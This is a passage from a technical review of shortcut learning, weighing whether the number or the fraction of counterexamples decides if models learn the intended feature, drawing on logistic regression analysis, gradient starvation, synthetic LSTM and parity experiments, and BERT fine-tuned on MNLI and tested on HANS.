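Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and treats the sum as the log-odds of a label. Here the intended feature is +1 for code and −1 for prose, with weight w, and the shortcut is +B for Spanish and −B for English, with weight v. B is larger than 1 if the language of the text is easier to read from it than whether it is code, and the numbers below use B = 2. The two features agree on Spanish code and English prose, where the log-odds of the correct label are m = w + Bv. They conflict on Spanish prose and English code, where the log-odds are c = w − Bv, so the model follows the intended feature there when c is positive. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur analysed this model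 in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) as an abstract version of telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

The loss over the whole training set is

(N − k) ln(1 + e^(−m)) + k ln(1 + e^(−c)).

Dividing by N gives the average loss, in which k and N appear only as the fraction q = k/N.

Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Call this probability P_m for majority examples and P_c for counterexamples. With B = 2 and a learning rate of η, one step on the average loss changes the log-odds as follows:

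change in m = η [5(1 − q) P_m − 3q P_c]

change in c = η [5q P_c − 3(1 − q) P_m]

The 5 and the 3 come from the scale. An update on a majority example raises both weights, which increases m by 4 + 1 = 5 units and decreases c by 4 − 1 = 3 units.

### Early updates follow the fraction

At the start, all weights are zero and both probabilities are one half. The first step changes c by η(4q − 1.5), so the model gets worse on conflict cases unless counterexamples make up more than 37.5% of the data, however many there are. This step points along the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, so a probe that uses only that difference always has the same direction as the first step.

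Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model early in training. The shortcut's early contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times a difference: the share of the data that has the shortcut with its usual label, minus the share that has it with the other label. For balanced classes, the comparison is the same as in logistic regression, with B²(1 − 2q) for the shortcut and 1 for the intended feature.

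The second theorem covers a slightly later stage. If the shortcut has less noise relative to its strength than the intended feature has, the output on majority examples comes almost entirely from the shortcut. The theorem requires the number of counterexamples in a class to grow no faster than n^(1−γ) for some positive γ, where n is the dataset size. With γ = 0.5, the number could grow without limit, as the square root of the dataset size, and the output at this stage would still come almost entirely from the shortcut. However, the number of steps needed to reach this stage depends on the input dimension and the learning rate, not the dataset size. With the number of steps fixed, the number of exposures to counterexamples already depends on their fraction.

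### How long the counterexamples need

As m grows, the push from the majority soon fades because P_m shrinks roughly as e^(−m). Meanwhile, P_c approaches one because the model gets the counterexamples wrong. Once 5q P_c exceeds 3(1 − q) P_m, the few counterexamples outweigh the majority examples and c begins to rise. The values in the table are computed from the two equations, starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 32, and ignore random differences between batches.

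| Fraction of counterexamples | Lowest log-odds on conflict cases | Steps until the log-odds turn positive | Exposures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.0 | 1,400 | 450 |
| 0.1% | −3.4 | 18,300 | 590 |
| 0.01% | −4.8 | 227,000 | 730 |

Diluting the counterexamples a hundredfold multiplies the number of training steps by about 160 but the number of exposures to counterexamples by only 1.6. For k = 100, the three rows correspond to 4.5 epochs at N = 10,000, 5.9 at N = 100,000 and 7.3 at N = 1,000,000.

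The slope a therefore depends on the training budget. If every run lasts 1,400 steps, the critical fraction is 1% at every N, so a = 1. If every run lasts one epoch, the critical count is about 490 at N = 100,000 and 615 at N = 1,000,000, so a is about 0.1. It is slightly above 0 because a larger majority makes the model rely more on the shortcut before the majority's gradient fades, and more counterexamples are then needed to reverse this.

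If the two features have the same scale (B = 1), this remainder disappears. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly for this case, using a slightly simpler loss. The log-odds on conflict cases are ln(1 + 2qt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The product qt equals the exposures times the learning rate, divided by the batch size, so majority examples have no effect. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues found the same kind of product in a small nonlinear network where each class consists of copies of one input. The network's confidence in a class depends on the class's share of the data multiplied by training time, so a class with a tenth of the share takes ten times as long to reach the same confidence.

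### The long run

If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without bound, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This classifier minimizes w² + v² while keeping m and c both at least 1. Without counterexamples, only the constraint on m applies, and the solution is w = 0.2 and v = 0.4, which gets every conflict case wrong. A single counterexample adds the constraint on c, which changes the solution to w = 1 and v = 0. The shortcut therefore has zero weight in the solution for any k of at least one, whatever the size of N.

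No real training run gets close to this limit. The shortcut keeps some weight, and its contribution Bv settles at ½ ln((N − k)/k), which is 2.3 nats when counterexamples make up 1% of the data and 4.6 nats when they make up 0.01%. Because w grows only as the logarithm of training time, the shortcut's contribution would take about 480 billion steps to fall to a tenth of the intended feature's at 1%, and 5 × 10²² steps at 0.01%. The model classifies conflict cases with features of ordinary strength correctly long before that. But if the shortcut is unusually strong in a test input, such as a text with many more Spanish words than any in training, the remaining weight can still produce a wrong answer.

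Nagarajan and colleagues tested for this leftover weight in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one in which an added shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the first copy until the ratio was 10 to 1, which changed neither the counterexamples nor the set of distinct majority images. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut when the test changed its strength and its correlation with the label. Dilution alone therefore made a difference at constant k.

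The same researchers identify a second problem, which affects even the long-run solution. The two-feature model cannot memorise examples, but a classifier with thousands of features can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the counterexamples, instead of using the intended feature for everything. Of these two solutions, the maximum-margin classifier is the one with smaller weights. In experiments on handwritten digits with 50,000 random features, the weights needed to fit a dataset grew with the number of images. Fitting a few counterexamples therefore adds little to the weights, and the classifier keeps the shortcut permanently.

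Let ‖w_min‖ be the size of the weights needed to fit the counterexamples by the intended features alone, and ‖w_all‖ the size needed to fit all the data that way. For B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues show that, informally, the weight on the shortcut is at least

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖).

‖w_min‖ grows with the number of counterexamples, k, and ‖w_all‖ grows with the total number of examples, N. The paper does not explain why these norms grow or give a law for their growth, but if both followed the same power of the number of examples, their ratio would depend only on k/N. The fraction would then matter however long training lasted. The norms could also explain why removing majority examples helped in Sagawa and colleagues' very large models, since this lowers ‖w_all‖ without changing ‖w_min‖.

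### Summed and averaged loss

Most training also includes regularisation, usually an L2 penalty of (λ/2)(w² + v²), which keeps the weights small. The penalty gives the loss a minimum at finite weights, so once training has converged, further training no longer changes the critical count. The count still depends on whether the penalty is added to the summed loss or the average loss.

At the minimum, the pull of the penalty on each weight equals the push from the data. For the summed loss with B = 2, this gives

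λw = (N − k) P_m + k P_c

λv = 2[(N − k) P_m − k P_c].

The critical count is the point where c = 0, which means w = 2v and P_c = ½. Substituting these values gives (N − k) P_m = 5k/6, and therefore m = 8k/(3λ). Since P_m = 1/(1 + e^m), the critical count satisfies

k = (3λ/8) ln(1.2N/k − 2.2).

N now appears only inside a logarithm. For the average loss, the same calculation applies with λN in place of λ. Dividing both sides by N leaves an equation in k/N alone, so the critical fraction is constant. The table compares the two cases, with penalties chosen so that they coincide at N = 10,000.

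| Critical count | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, λ = 0.001 | 3 | 24 | 234 | 2,339 |
| Summed loss, λ = 10 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 39 |

With the average loss, adding majority examples shrinks each counterexample's share of the loss but leaves the penalty unchanged. With the summed loss, each counterexample keeps its full weight against the penalty, and additional majority examples matter little because the model already fits them. The slope a is 1 in the first row and about 0.1 in the second. Changing how a program scales its penalty can therefore change whether the number or the fraction appears to matter. The software often determines this scaling. The scikit-learn library fits logistic regression to a summed loss, whereas code for neural networks usually averages over the batch.

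### Early stopping and the learning rate

Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty, because it limits how far weights that start near zero can grow. Training for T steps at learning rate η is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty with coefficient λ = 1/(ηT) to the average loss. If the number of steps is fixed, this coefficient is the same at every N, as in the first row of the table. If the number of epochs is fixed instead, T grows in proportion to N and the coefficient shrinks as 1/N, which is equivalent to adding a constant penalty to the summed loss, as in the second row.

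Many developers stop training when accuracy on a validation set no longer improves. If that set has the same mixture as the training data, this rule favours the shortcut. In the two-feature model with 0.01% counterexamples, accuracy reaches 99.99% after the first step and cannot improve until step 227,000, so a developer who watched only accuracy would stop far too soon. The loss would keep falling between those steps, but by very small amounts. A developer could detect the problem by including enough conflict cases in the validation set, but would then be using those cases to choose the model.

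The equations depend on the learning rate multiplied by the number of exposures and divided by the batch size. If the learning rate stays at 0.1, raising the batch size from 32 to 256 therefore increases the 450 exposures in the first row of the steps table to about 3,600. Many runs also lower the learning rate as they go, so comparisons between datasets of different sizes should either keep the whole schedule the same relative to the length of the run or report the sum of learning rates over all exposures. Experiments on rare triggers in language models measure the effect of the learning rate directly.

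### Importance weights

A developer who cannot obtain more counterexamples can give the existing ones more weight in the loss. An importance weight multiplies an example's loss, so a weight of 10 has the same effect on the summed loss as ten copies of the example. Weighting raises the effective fraction of counterexamples without changing the number of distinct ones, so it is a useful way to test the fraction's effect alone.

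Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, ran this test on classes rather than on counterexamples. They trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. By the end, they found no clear relation between the weights and that number. They combined nine runs for each weighting by vote, and on average 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Among single runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. The weights also had little effect when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the networks could still fit every label.

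The long-run analysis predicts this, because the maximum-margin classifier depends on where the training examples lie, and copying or weighting the examples doesn't move them. In the two-feature model, a weight of 100 on each counterexample reduces the shortcut's final contribution by 2.3 nats, a constant that matters less as w grows. But the effect fades slowly. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. This usually takes three or four epochs, but under the more extreme weights the model's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. At ordinary training lengths, the weights still influenced the predictions.

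In another experiment, they removed part of one class instead of reducing its weight. This did change the final predictions, with the networks assigning more images to the class that remained whole. Reweighting the classes to have equal total weight did not correct the skew, which is evidence against the effective fraction as the deciding quantity in long training. It does not establish that the number decides, because removing images from one class also changes the ratio of distinct images between the classes.

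Regularisation restores some of the influence of importance weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty did so but that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They attribute the difference to the size of the network's weights, since only the L2 penalty prevents them from growing without limit. Importance weights also had an effect in residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, but the effect vanished when they removed the normalisation. They could not explain this, because the final-layer weights still grew large. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the recovery as partial, with its extent depending on settings unrelated to the importance weights.

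Byrd and Lipton object to this dependence, and ask how anyone should choose an L2 penalty to get the intended weighting. The penalty equations show why the dependence arises. If each counterexample has weight r, then rk replaces k in the term for counterexamples. With the average loss and λ = 0.001, a weight of 10 at N = 100,000 lowers the critical count from 234 to about 24. A smaller λ would lower the critical count even without weighting, so the weight would have less effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a general theory of the fading effect, based on the solutions that gradient descent favours and their margins. The paper also covers methods that learn the importance weights together with the model.

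A different loss can make the effect of importance weights permanent. The loss used so far falls exponentially once the model fits an example, so a difference in frequency changes the log-odds by a constant. If the loss instead falls only as 1/m and 1/c, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the intended feature's stays constant as the weights grow. In the two-feature model with B = 2, this ratio is 78% when counterexamples make up 1% of the data and 97% when they make up 0.01%. The model still gets conflict cases right in the long run, but the fraction of counterexamples permanently affects its margin on them. When the fraction is 1%, giving each counterexample a weight of 99 balances the two groups and removes the shortcut completely.

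Developers can also apply the weights while they still have an effect. Because the shortcut dominates early in training, Yang and colleagues find the counterexamples by grouping each class's training examples by the network's output in the first few epochs. They then sample from the smaller groups more often. They report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on several image datasets. This sampling shows the network counterexamples more often without adding distinct ones, so its success suggests that at practical training lengths, many networks need more exposures to counterexamples rather than more distinct counterexamples.

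### Gradient starvation

In the two-feature model, the majority examples stop contributing to the gradient once the model fits them with the help of the shortcut. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction λ also have a second, equally informative one. Training stops when the network reaches a chosen confidence on every example in the class. Under mild assumptions, the network's log-odds for an input with only the rarer feature are then at most λ times those for the common feature. If training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network's confidence from the rarer feature alone is at most 72% when a tenth of the examples have it, and 52% when a hundredth do. Under this stopping rule, the bound depends on the fraction, so a larger dataset with the same proportions would not raise it.

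One experiment illustrated the effect with photographs in which all the dogs had been brightened and all the cats darkened. A standard network classified altered test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right, which is below chance. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training images, but brightness alone was enough to label every image correctly.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They studied very wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear functions of their weights during training. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength under a summed loss with an L2 penalty. A feature's strength, as they define it, depends on the whole training set, so repeating majority examples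 can strengthen the shortcut without changing any individual text. This fits the slow rise from 17 to 39 in the summed-loss row above.

Gradient starvation also makes it less likely that extra majority examples will help the network learn the intended feature. Once the network labels Spanish code correctly by its language, the gradients from those examples are close to zero. The network then has to learn from the counterexamples both to detect the intended feature and to prioritize it over the language.

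As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises the network's squared outputs instead of its squared weights. In the two-feature model, the penalty applies to m and c separately, and the penalised loss is lowest at the same value for both. When m and c are equal, v = 0, so the final solution does not use the shortcut for any k of at least one and any N. The fraction still affects how long training takes to reach that solution.

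One test of spectral decoupling used coloured handwritten digits, where the colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. When the test images contained only colour, both it and the standard network were right 9.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from following the colour. But it had also learned the shapes and was less confident about the colour, so its predictions usually followed the shapes.

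On photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%. In both comparisons the number and fraction of counterexamples stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from how the network learned from them. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the method for the digits on the test distribution, and the version for the photographs had four separately tuned settings.

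## Small networks trained on synthetic tasks

In a synthetic task, a researcher can fix the number of counterexamples and generate any number of majority examples. Jha and colleagues did this in the first version of *When does data augmentation help generalization in NLP?* (2020), increasing the starting training set from 100,000 sequences to 10 million. The revised version, the source of the figure of about 2,000 counterexamples, always starts from 200,000 sequences.

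### The task

Each input is a sequence of five numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The numbers act as arbitrary symbols, like words. The shortcut is the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence, and the label is 1 if and only if the sequence has the intended feature. The first version compares five intended features:

| Intended feature | Example that also contains the shortcut | Difficulty |
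|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs somewhere | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.50 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 2 2 11 12 4 | 0.52 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 2 4 11 12 2 | 0.55 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 11 12 2 2 4 | 1.43 |
| The first number occurs again later | 2 11 2 12 4 | 1.54 |

The researchers measured each feature's difficulty by training the same kind of network to detect that feature alone, from 200,000 examples, and adding up the network's loss over all epochs. Features that take longer to learn score higher. Detecting a 1 is exactly as hard as detecting a 2, so in the first row the intended feature and the shortcut are equally hard. The revised version uses four intended features and measures their difficulty in bits.

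The classifier is a small LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries memory from each step to the next. The numbers that form the intended feature in training never form it in the test, so a network that has only memorised that "3 3" means label 1 will fail on "8 8".

In the main experiment, Jha and colleagues began with 200,000 sequences, half containing both features and half containing neither. They added between 10 and 100,000 counterexamples and trained networks from five random starting points.

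### How difficulty changes the critical count

When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, ten counterexamples (0.005% of the data) brought the error on conflict cases almost to zero. The two-feature model of gradient training predicts something similar when the features have equal scale. The log-odds on conflict cases then turn positive as soon as the network starts learning from any counterexamples.

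Ten counterexamples made almost no difference for the two hardest features. The error for these features reached zero only when counterexamples made up a third of the training set (100,000 of 300,000). The hardest features needed up to ten thousand times as many counterexamples as the easiest, given the same starting training set size.

Gradient starvation may be part of the explanation, because it leaves the network to learn the harder features mostly from the counterexamples. In a control experiment, adding majority examples without any counterexamples lowered neither kind of error, which fits this explanation. In another, the researchers replaced majority examples with counterexamples instead of adding counterexamples, and the results were much the same, so the larger training set does not explain the benefit of counterexamples.

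The networks also needed slightly more counterexamples when the researchers flipped some labels at random, as the Bayesian calculation predicts. Batch sizes from 16 to 64 made no difference. With a vocabulary of only 500 numbers, the networks could not learn the intended features even without a competing shortcut, and no number of counterexamples helped.

### Why both kinds are necessary

There are two kinds of counterexamples, and the number of each matters separately. Suppose the developer in the running example adds Spanish prose but no English code. The rule "answer 'code' only if the text is both code and Spanish" then fits every training example but gets all English code wrong. If she instead adds English code but no Spanish prose, the rule "answer 'code' if the text is code or Spanish" fits every training example but gets all Spanish prose wrong. In either case, adding more counterexamples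 of the same kind would not rule out the faulty rule.

Accordingly, weak-only counterexamples, which have the shortcut without the intended feature, lowered the LSTMs' error on weak-only test cases but barely changed it on strong-only ones. The exception was when the intended feature was the presence of a 1, and a few weak-only counterexamples removed both errors. Strong-only counterexamples, which have the intended feature without the shortcut, always helped on strong-only cases. They also helped on weak-only cases if the intended feature was easy enough to learn. With a hard feature, the network learned to output the label 1 when the input contained the intended feature, but it still output 1 when the input contained only the shortcut, a 2.

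Jha and colleagues find this last result interesting because the shortcut had become redundant, so keeping it could only hurt. The harm could appear only on the test, because without weak-only counterexamples, no training example penalises the network for treating a 2 as a sign of label 1.

In the revised version, the researchers varied the number of each kind of counterexample independently, from 0 to 100,000. The networks failed to learn the intended feature when one kind was nearly absent. The exception was the easiest feature, which they still learned with 100,000 counterexamples of one kind and 10 of the other, a ratio of 10,000 to 1.

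The revised version also describes two phases. With up to about 2,000 counterexamples, or 1% of the starting data, the networks mostly replaced the original shortcut with another one. They began to rely on the intended feature only when there were more counterexamples. An experimenter who tested only one kind of conflict case could therefore see a large improvement in the first phase and greatly underestimate the critical count.

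Additional shortcuts further increase the number of counterexamples needed. In one experiment, up to three different symbols agreed with the label, and each strong-only counterexample was guaranteed to lack only one of them. With the same total number of counterexamples, the error on strong-only cases rose with the number of shortcuts. When the counterexamples contained none of the shortcuts, three shortcuts were no harder to overcome than one. The number that matters is therefore how many counterexamples separate the intended feature from everything else that predicts the label. Developers may find such counterexamples hard to produce. For example, English code that also lacks every other sign of code-related text, such as a licence notice or a file name, is harder to find than English code in general.

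### From 100,000 to 10 million sequences

The experiment with varying N directly tests whether dilution weakens the effect of counterexamples. For most features, enlarging the training set while keeping the number of counterexamples constant had no substantial effect on either kind of error. Jha and colleagues had expected 5,000 counterexamples to have less effect in a training set of 10 million than in one of 100,000. They report in their abstract that the number of counterexamples needed for a given error rate was in many cases independent of the amount of training data.

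Over this range, the fraction of counterexamples falls by a factor of up to a hundred. If a constant fraction were necessary, the critical count would have to rise by the same factor, which would be easy to see in the error curves. The slope a is therefore much closer to 0 than to 1 for the features that showed no dilution.

In the set of 10 million, however, counterexamples appeared to lose some of their effect when there were fewer than 50,000 (about 0.5% of the data). Dilution also mattered more for the two hardest features. The Bayesian calculation with imperfect detection predicts this pattern, since networks presumably make more mistakes recognising harder features.

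Two features of the training procedure favoured a constant count. Training stopped once the error had not improved for five epochs, rather than after a fixed number of steps, so a larger dataset did not automatically mean fewer exposures to each example. The researchers also used test error to decide when to stop, and the test set included conflict cases, so training could continue for as long as the network was improving on them. This is a smaller concern because some experiments were repeated with validation error and gave the same results. The experiments with different dataset sizes also used fewer random starting points than the others because of the computation they required.

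### What the authors claimed, and when

In Jha's earliest results, models learned the general rule after about 20 counterexamples, whether these made up half of the relevant examples or only 1%. The language model BERT seemed to need about 20 for each of 30 sentence templates, or about 600 in total.

In the later experiments, 20 counterexamples were more than enough for a model to learn to detect a 1 but far too few for it to learn to detect repeated neighbours, which suggests that the figure of 20 applies only to easy features. The finding that the count stayed constant while the fraction changed has stronger support, because the first full version of the paper reported it over a much wider range of N.

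The revised abstract drops the claim of independence, but the revised experiments do not refute the earlier result because they hardly vary N. The runs with up to 10 million sequences are still relevant evidence for a count threshold, but they used only one small architecture and five-symbol inputs, and the revised paper no longer bases a main claim on them.

### Availability against predictivity

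The large effect of difficulty fits an earlier result by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues summarize in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Image models given two equally predictive features tended to represent just one of them, usually the one that a linear classifier could most easily decode from the untrained network. Models sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because it had a simpler, linear relation to the label.

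Hermann and colleagues then varied predictivity and availability separately. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label. Its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it, which corresponds roughly to extractability. Each training example starts as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature, and the sign of each number indicates a label. A random projection turns the two numbers into a vector of 100 values. To make the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity, the researchers multiplied its contribution to this vector by as much as 64.

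The training sets always contained 3,200 examples. The intended feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right between 50% and 90% of the time. When the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, about 320 examples should be counterexamples, and in about 160 the shortcut should be right while the intended feature is wrong. The best classifier for this mixture uses both features but gives the intended one about two and a half times as much weight. Because even the best classifier uses the shortcut, the researchers measured how much more a model relied on it than this classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1.

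When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one network reached a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it.

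This result differs from that of the logistic regression model of gradient training, in which a shortcut of larger scale dominated for a long time, because the data are different. If neither feature is always right, a linear model's loss has a minimum at finite weights, where a smaller weight on the shortcut cancels out its larger scale. If the intended feature is always right, no such minimum exists without regularisation, and the shortcut loses its influence only slowly.

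The paper also derives a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations. If the intended feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, their μ values are 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the intended feature. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time needs about five times the intended feature's amplification. These thresholds are rough because the derivation assumes little variation within each class and uses a quadratic approximation for part of the network's kernel, the function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs.

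The accompanying proof that linear networks are unbiased is weaker evidence than the experiments with trained linear models. The proof measures bias by whether rescaling a feature changes the form of the learned function, ignoring the function's overall size. In the proof's simplified setting, a linear network can learn only one form, so the measure is zero by construction. When written in terms of the original two numbers, that function still weights each feature by a²μ, which favours the more available one.

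Changing the shortcut's predictivity at N = 3,200 changes both the number and the fraction of counterexamples, so the experiments cannot show whether a larger dataset with the same mixture would reduce the bias. They do show that neither quantity is enough to predict what a network learns, because varying availability changed the outcome while both stayed fixed.

The same was true of images. In one test, a coloured circle served as the shortcut and a coloured square as the intended feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as it became larger relative to the square. At a size ratio of 4, it favoured the circle even when the circle was less predictive. In another test, networks learned to classify birds in composite pictures where the background often matched the type of bird. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy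 on pictures with a mismatched background. Developers may therefore need fewer counterexamples if they make the shortcut less prominent in the majority examples.

### Parity tasks with fresh data

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, controlled the difficulty of features more precisely. Their inputs are strings of bits with values +1 and −1. A parity feature is the product of a chosen set of bits, and it becomes much harder to learn as the set grows, because changing any bit in the set reverses the sign of the product. In a typical experiment, the intended feature was the parity of ten bits and the shortcut was the parity of four others. The intended feature always determined the label, and the shortcut agreed with the label in a fraction λ of the examples, so the fraction of counterexamples was 1 − λ.

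The networks had two layers and 100 hidden units. In the main experiments, the researchers trained them online, using new examples in each batch instead of a fixed training set. They measured how long a network took to learn the intended feature almost completely. This took longer when the correlation was stronger or the shortcut was simpler, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature caused a delay. But networks still eventually learned the intended feature perfectly when only 1% of the examples were counterexamples.

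Part of the theory explains the delay. Suppose one part of the network has already learned the shortcut and gives the shortcut's label a probability of λ, the fraction of training examples on which that label is correct. The gradient that teaches the rest of the network the intended feature then shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its size on balanced data. It shrinks because the network already predicts the labels of most examples well, so each of these majority examples contributes little. Each counterexample contributes more because the network gives its correct label a probability of only 1 − λ. With 1% counterexamples, one counterexample contributes as much as 99 majority examples, so the two groups contribute equally in total.

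This result makes it possible to estimate a critical count, although Qiu and colleagues do not do so. Assume that learning time is inversely proportional to the gradient, and that a network needs 10,000 examples when the two features are uncorrelated:

| Fraction of counterexamples | Relative gradient | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 27,800 | 2,780 |
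| 1% | 0.040 | 252,500 | 2,525 |
| 0.1% | 0.0040 | 2,502,500 | 2,503 |

When counterexamples make up less than 10% of the data, the number needed hardly changes as their fraction falls, while the total amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. Every counterexample in online training is new, so the number of exposures equals the number of distinct counterexamples. The estimate is rough because the gradient result applies only while the rest of the network contributes almost nothing to the output. But it agrees with the logistic regression model, in which diluting the counterexamples only slightly increased the number of exposures needed.

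The researchers also report that learning time changed little with λ up to a threshold and then rose suddenly. They suggest that the shortcut's gradient overtakes that of the intended feature only above some correlation, and that a strongly correlated shortcut is much harder to unlearn. The gradient formula alone would produce a similar curve. It implies 4% more training time at λ = 0.6 and 19% more at 0.7, but 2.8 times as much at 0.9 and 25 times as much at 0.99. A sharp rise in learning time as counterexamples become rare is therefore compatible with a constant critical count.

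With a limited dataset, the same delay led to worse performance on the intended feature. The main experiments do not hold the number of counterexamples constant while varying the size of a fixed training set, so they do not show how far repeated passes over a few counterexamples can replace new ones.

### What remains of the shortcut

Learning the intended feature did not remove the shortcut from the network. In the parity tasks, separate groups of hidden units specialised in the two features. The shortcut faded as training continued when λ was around 0.6, but it remained at high λ, even with regularisation.

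The fraction of counterexamples determines how much of the shortcut remains, even when their number determines whether the network gets ordinary conflict cases right. This follows from the loss that Qiu and colleagues use. Let γ_c and γ_s be the log-odds contributed by the intended feature and the shortcut, and let λ be the fraction of training examples that are not counterexamples. The γ_s that minimises this loss falls from ln(λ/(1 − λ)) when the intended feature contributes nothing to half that value when γ_c is very large. With 1% counterexamples, it falls from 4.6 nats to 2.3 and stays there, as in the logistic regression model. Qiu and colleagues state instead that the best γ_s goes to zero as γ_c grows without limit.

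Retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced the weights on the shortcut units and raised accuracy on conflict cases. The gain was largest early in training, when the network's confidence in the intended feature was still low. A small amount of balanced data produced most of the gain.

Methods that find counterexamples from a network's early mistakes were less dependable. For example, Yang and colleagues' method worked on parity tasks, where the network learned the shortcut well before the intended feature, but failed on "staircase" tasks. In staircase tasks, both features consist of parts of increasing difficulty, and the network learns them at the same time. The overlap between the method's selected examples and the true counterexamples stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 in these tasks, and sampling the selected examples more often did not improve worst-group accuracy.

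## Fine-tuned language models

The small networks in Jha and colleagues' experiments started from random weights. A pre-trained language model has already learned to predict words in a large body of text and may already represent the intended feature when fine-tuning begins, so it should need fewer counterexamples than they did.

The main experiments on this question date from 2019 to 2021 and used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, which is small by current standards. Nearly all of the experiments also kept the size of the fine-tuning set, N, almost constant. Their results therefore roughly indicate how small the number and the fraction of counterexamples can be, but do little to show which of the two matters.

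### The same counterexamples, with and without pre-training

Much of this work uses MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs for natural language inference. When every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the second usually follows from the first, perhaps because crowdworkers saved effort by reusing words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted 2,158 pairs that fit this pattern and 261 counterexamples.

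The 261 counterexamples are 0.07% of MNLI but 11% of its pairs with complete overlap, so testing the fraction hypothesis on such data requires first choosing the denominator. The 261 are also weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those correctly with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else.

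To find out which rule models learn from MNLI, McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs with complete word overlap. In half of them, the second sentence follows from the first. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT almost always answered that it does. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other researchers had found that BERT represents the difference between subjects and objects, so the failure probably lay in how the fine-tuned model used this information.

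Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on MNLI, in which they counted 727 counterexamples, or 0.18% of the data. A network with BERT's architecture but random initial weights scored 49.9% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Pre-trained BERT scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pre-trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. All three were fine-tuned on the same dataset, so neither the number nor the fraction of counterexamples can explain these differences.

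The pre-trained models still depended on the counterexamples. Tu and colleagues removed pairs in which the second sentence does not follow, starting with those that had the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, about 25,000 pairs, most pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing equally many random pairs did no harm. Only 727 of the removed pairs had full overlap, but the models may also have learned something about the shortcut from those with partial overlap. The number of counterexamples, k, therefore has no sharp value in a natural dataset. This comparison doesn't separate the two hypotheses, because N fell by only 6%.

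The number of exposures mattered too. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stopped improving after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. With 727 counterexamples, three epochs give about 2,200 exposures and ten give about 7,300. The training loss on high-overlap pairs that contradict the shortcut took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Early stopping based on MNLI accuracy would therefore miss the later gains on HANS, as the two-feature model predicts.

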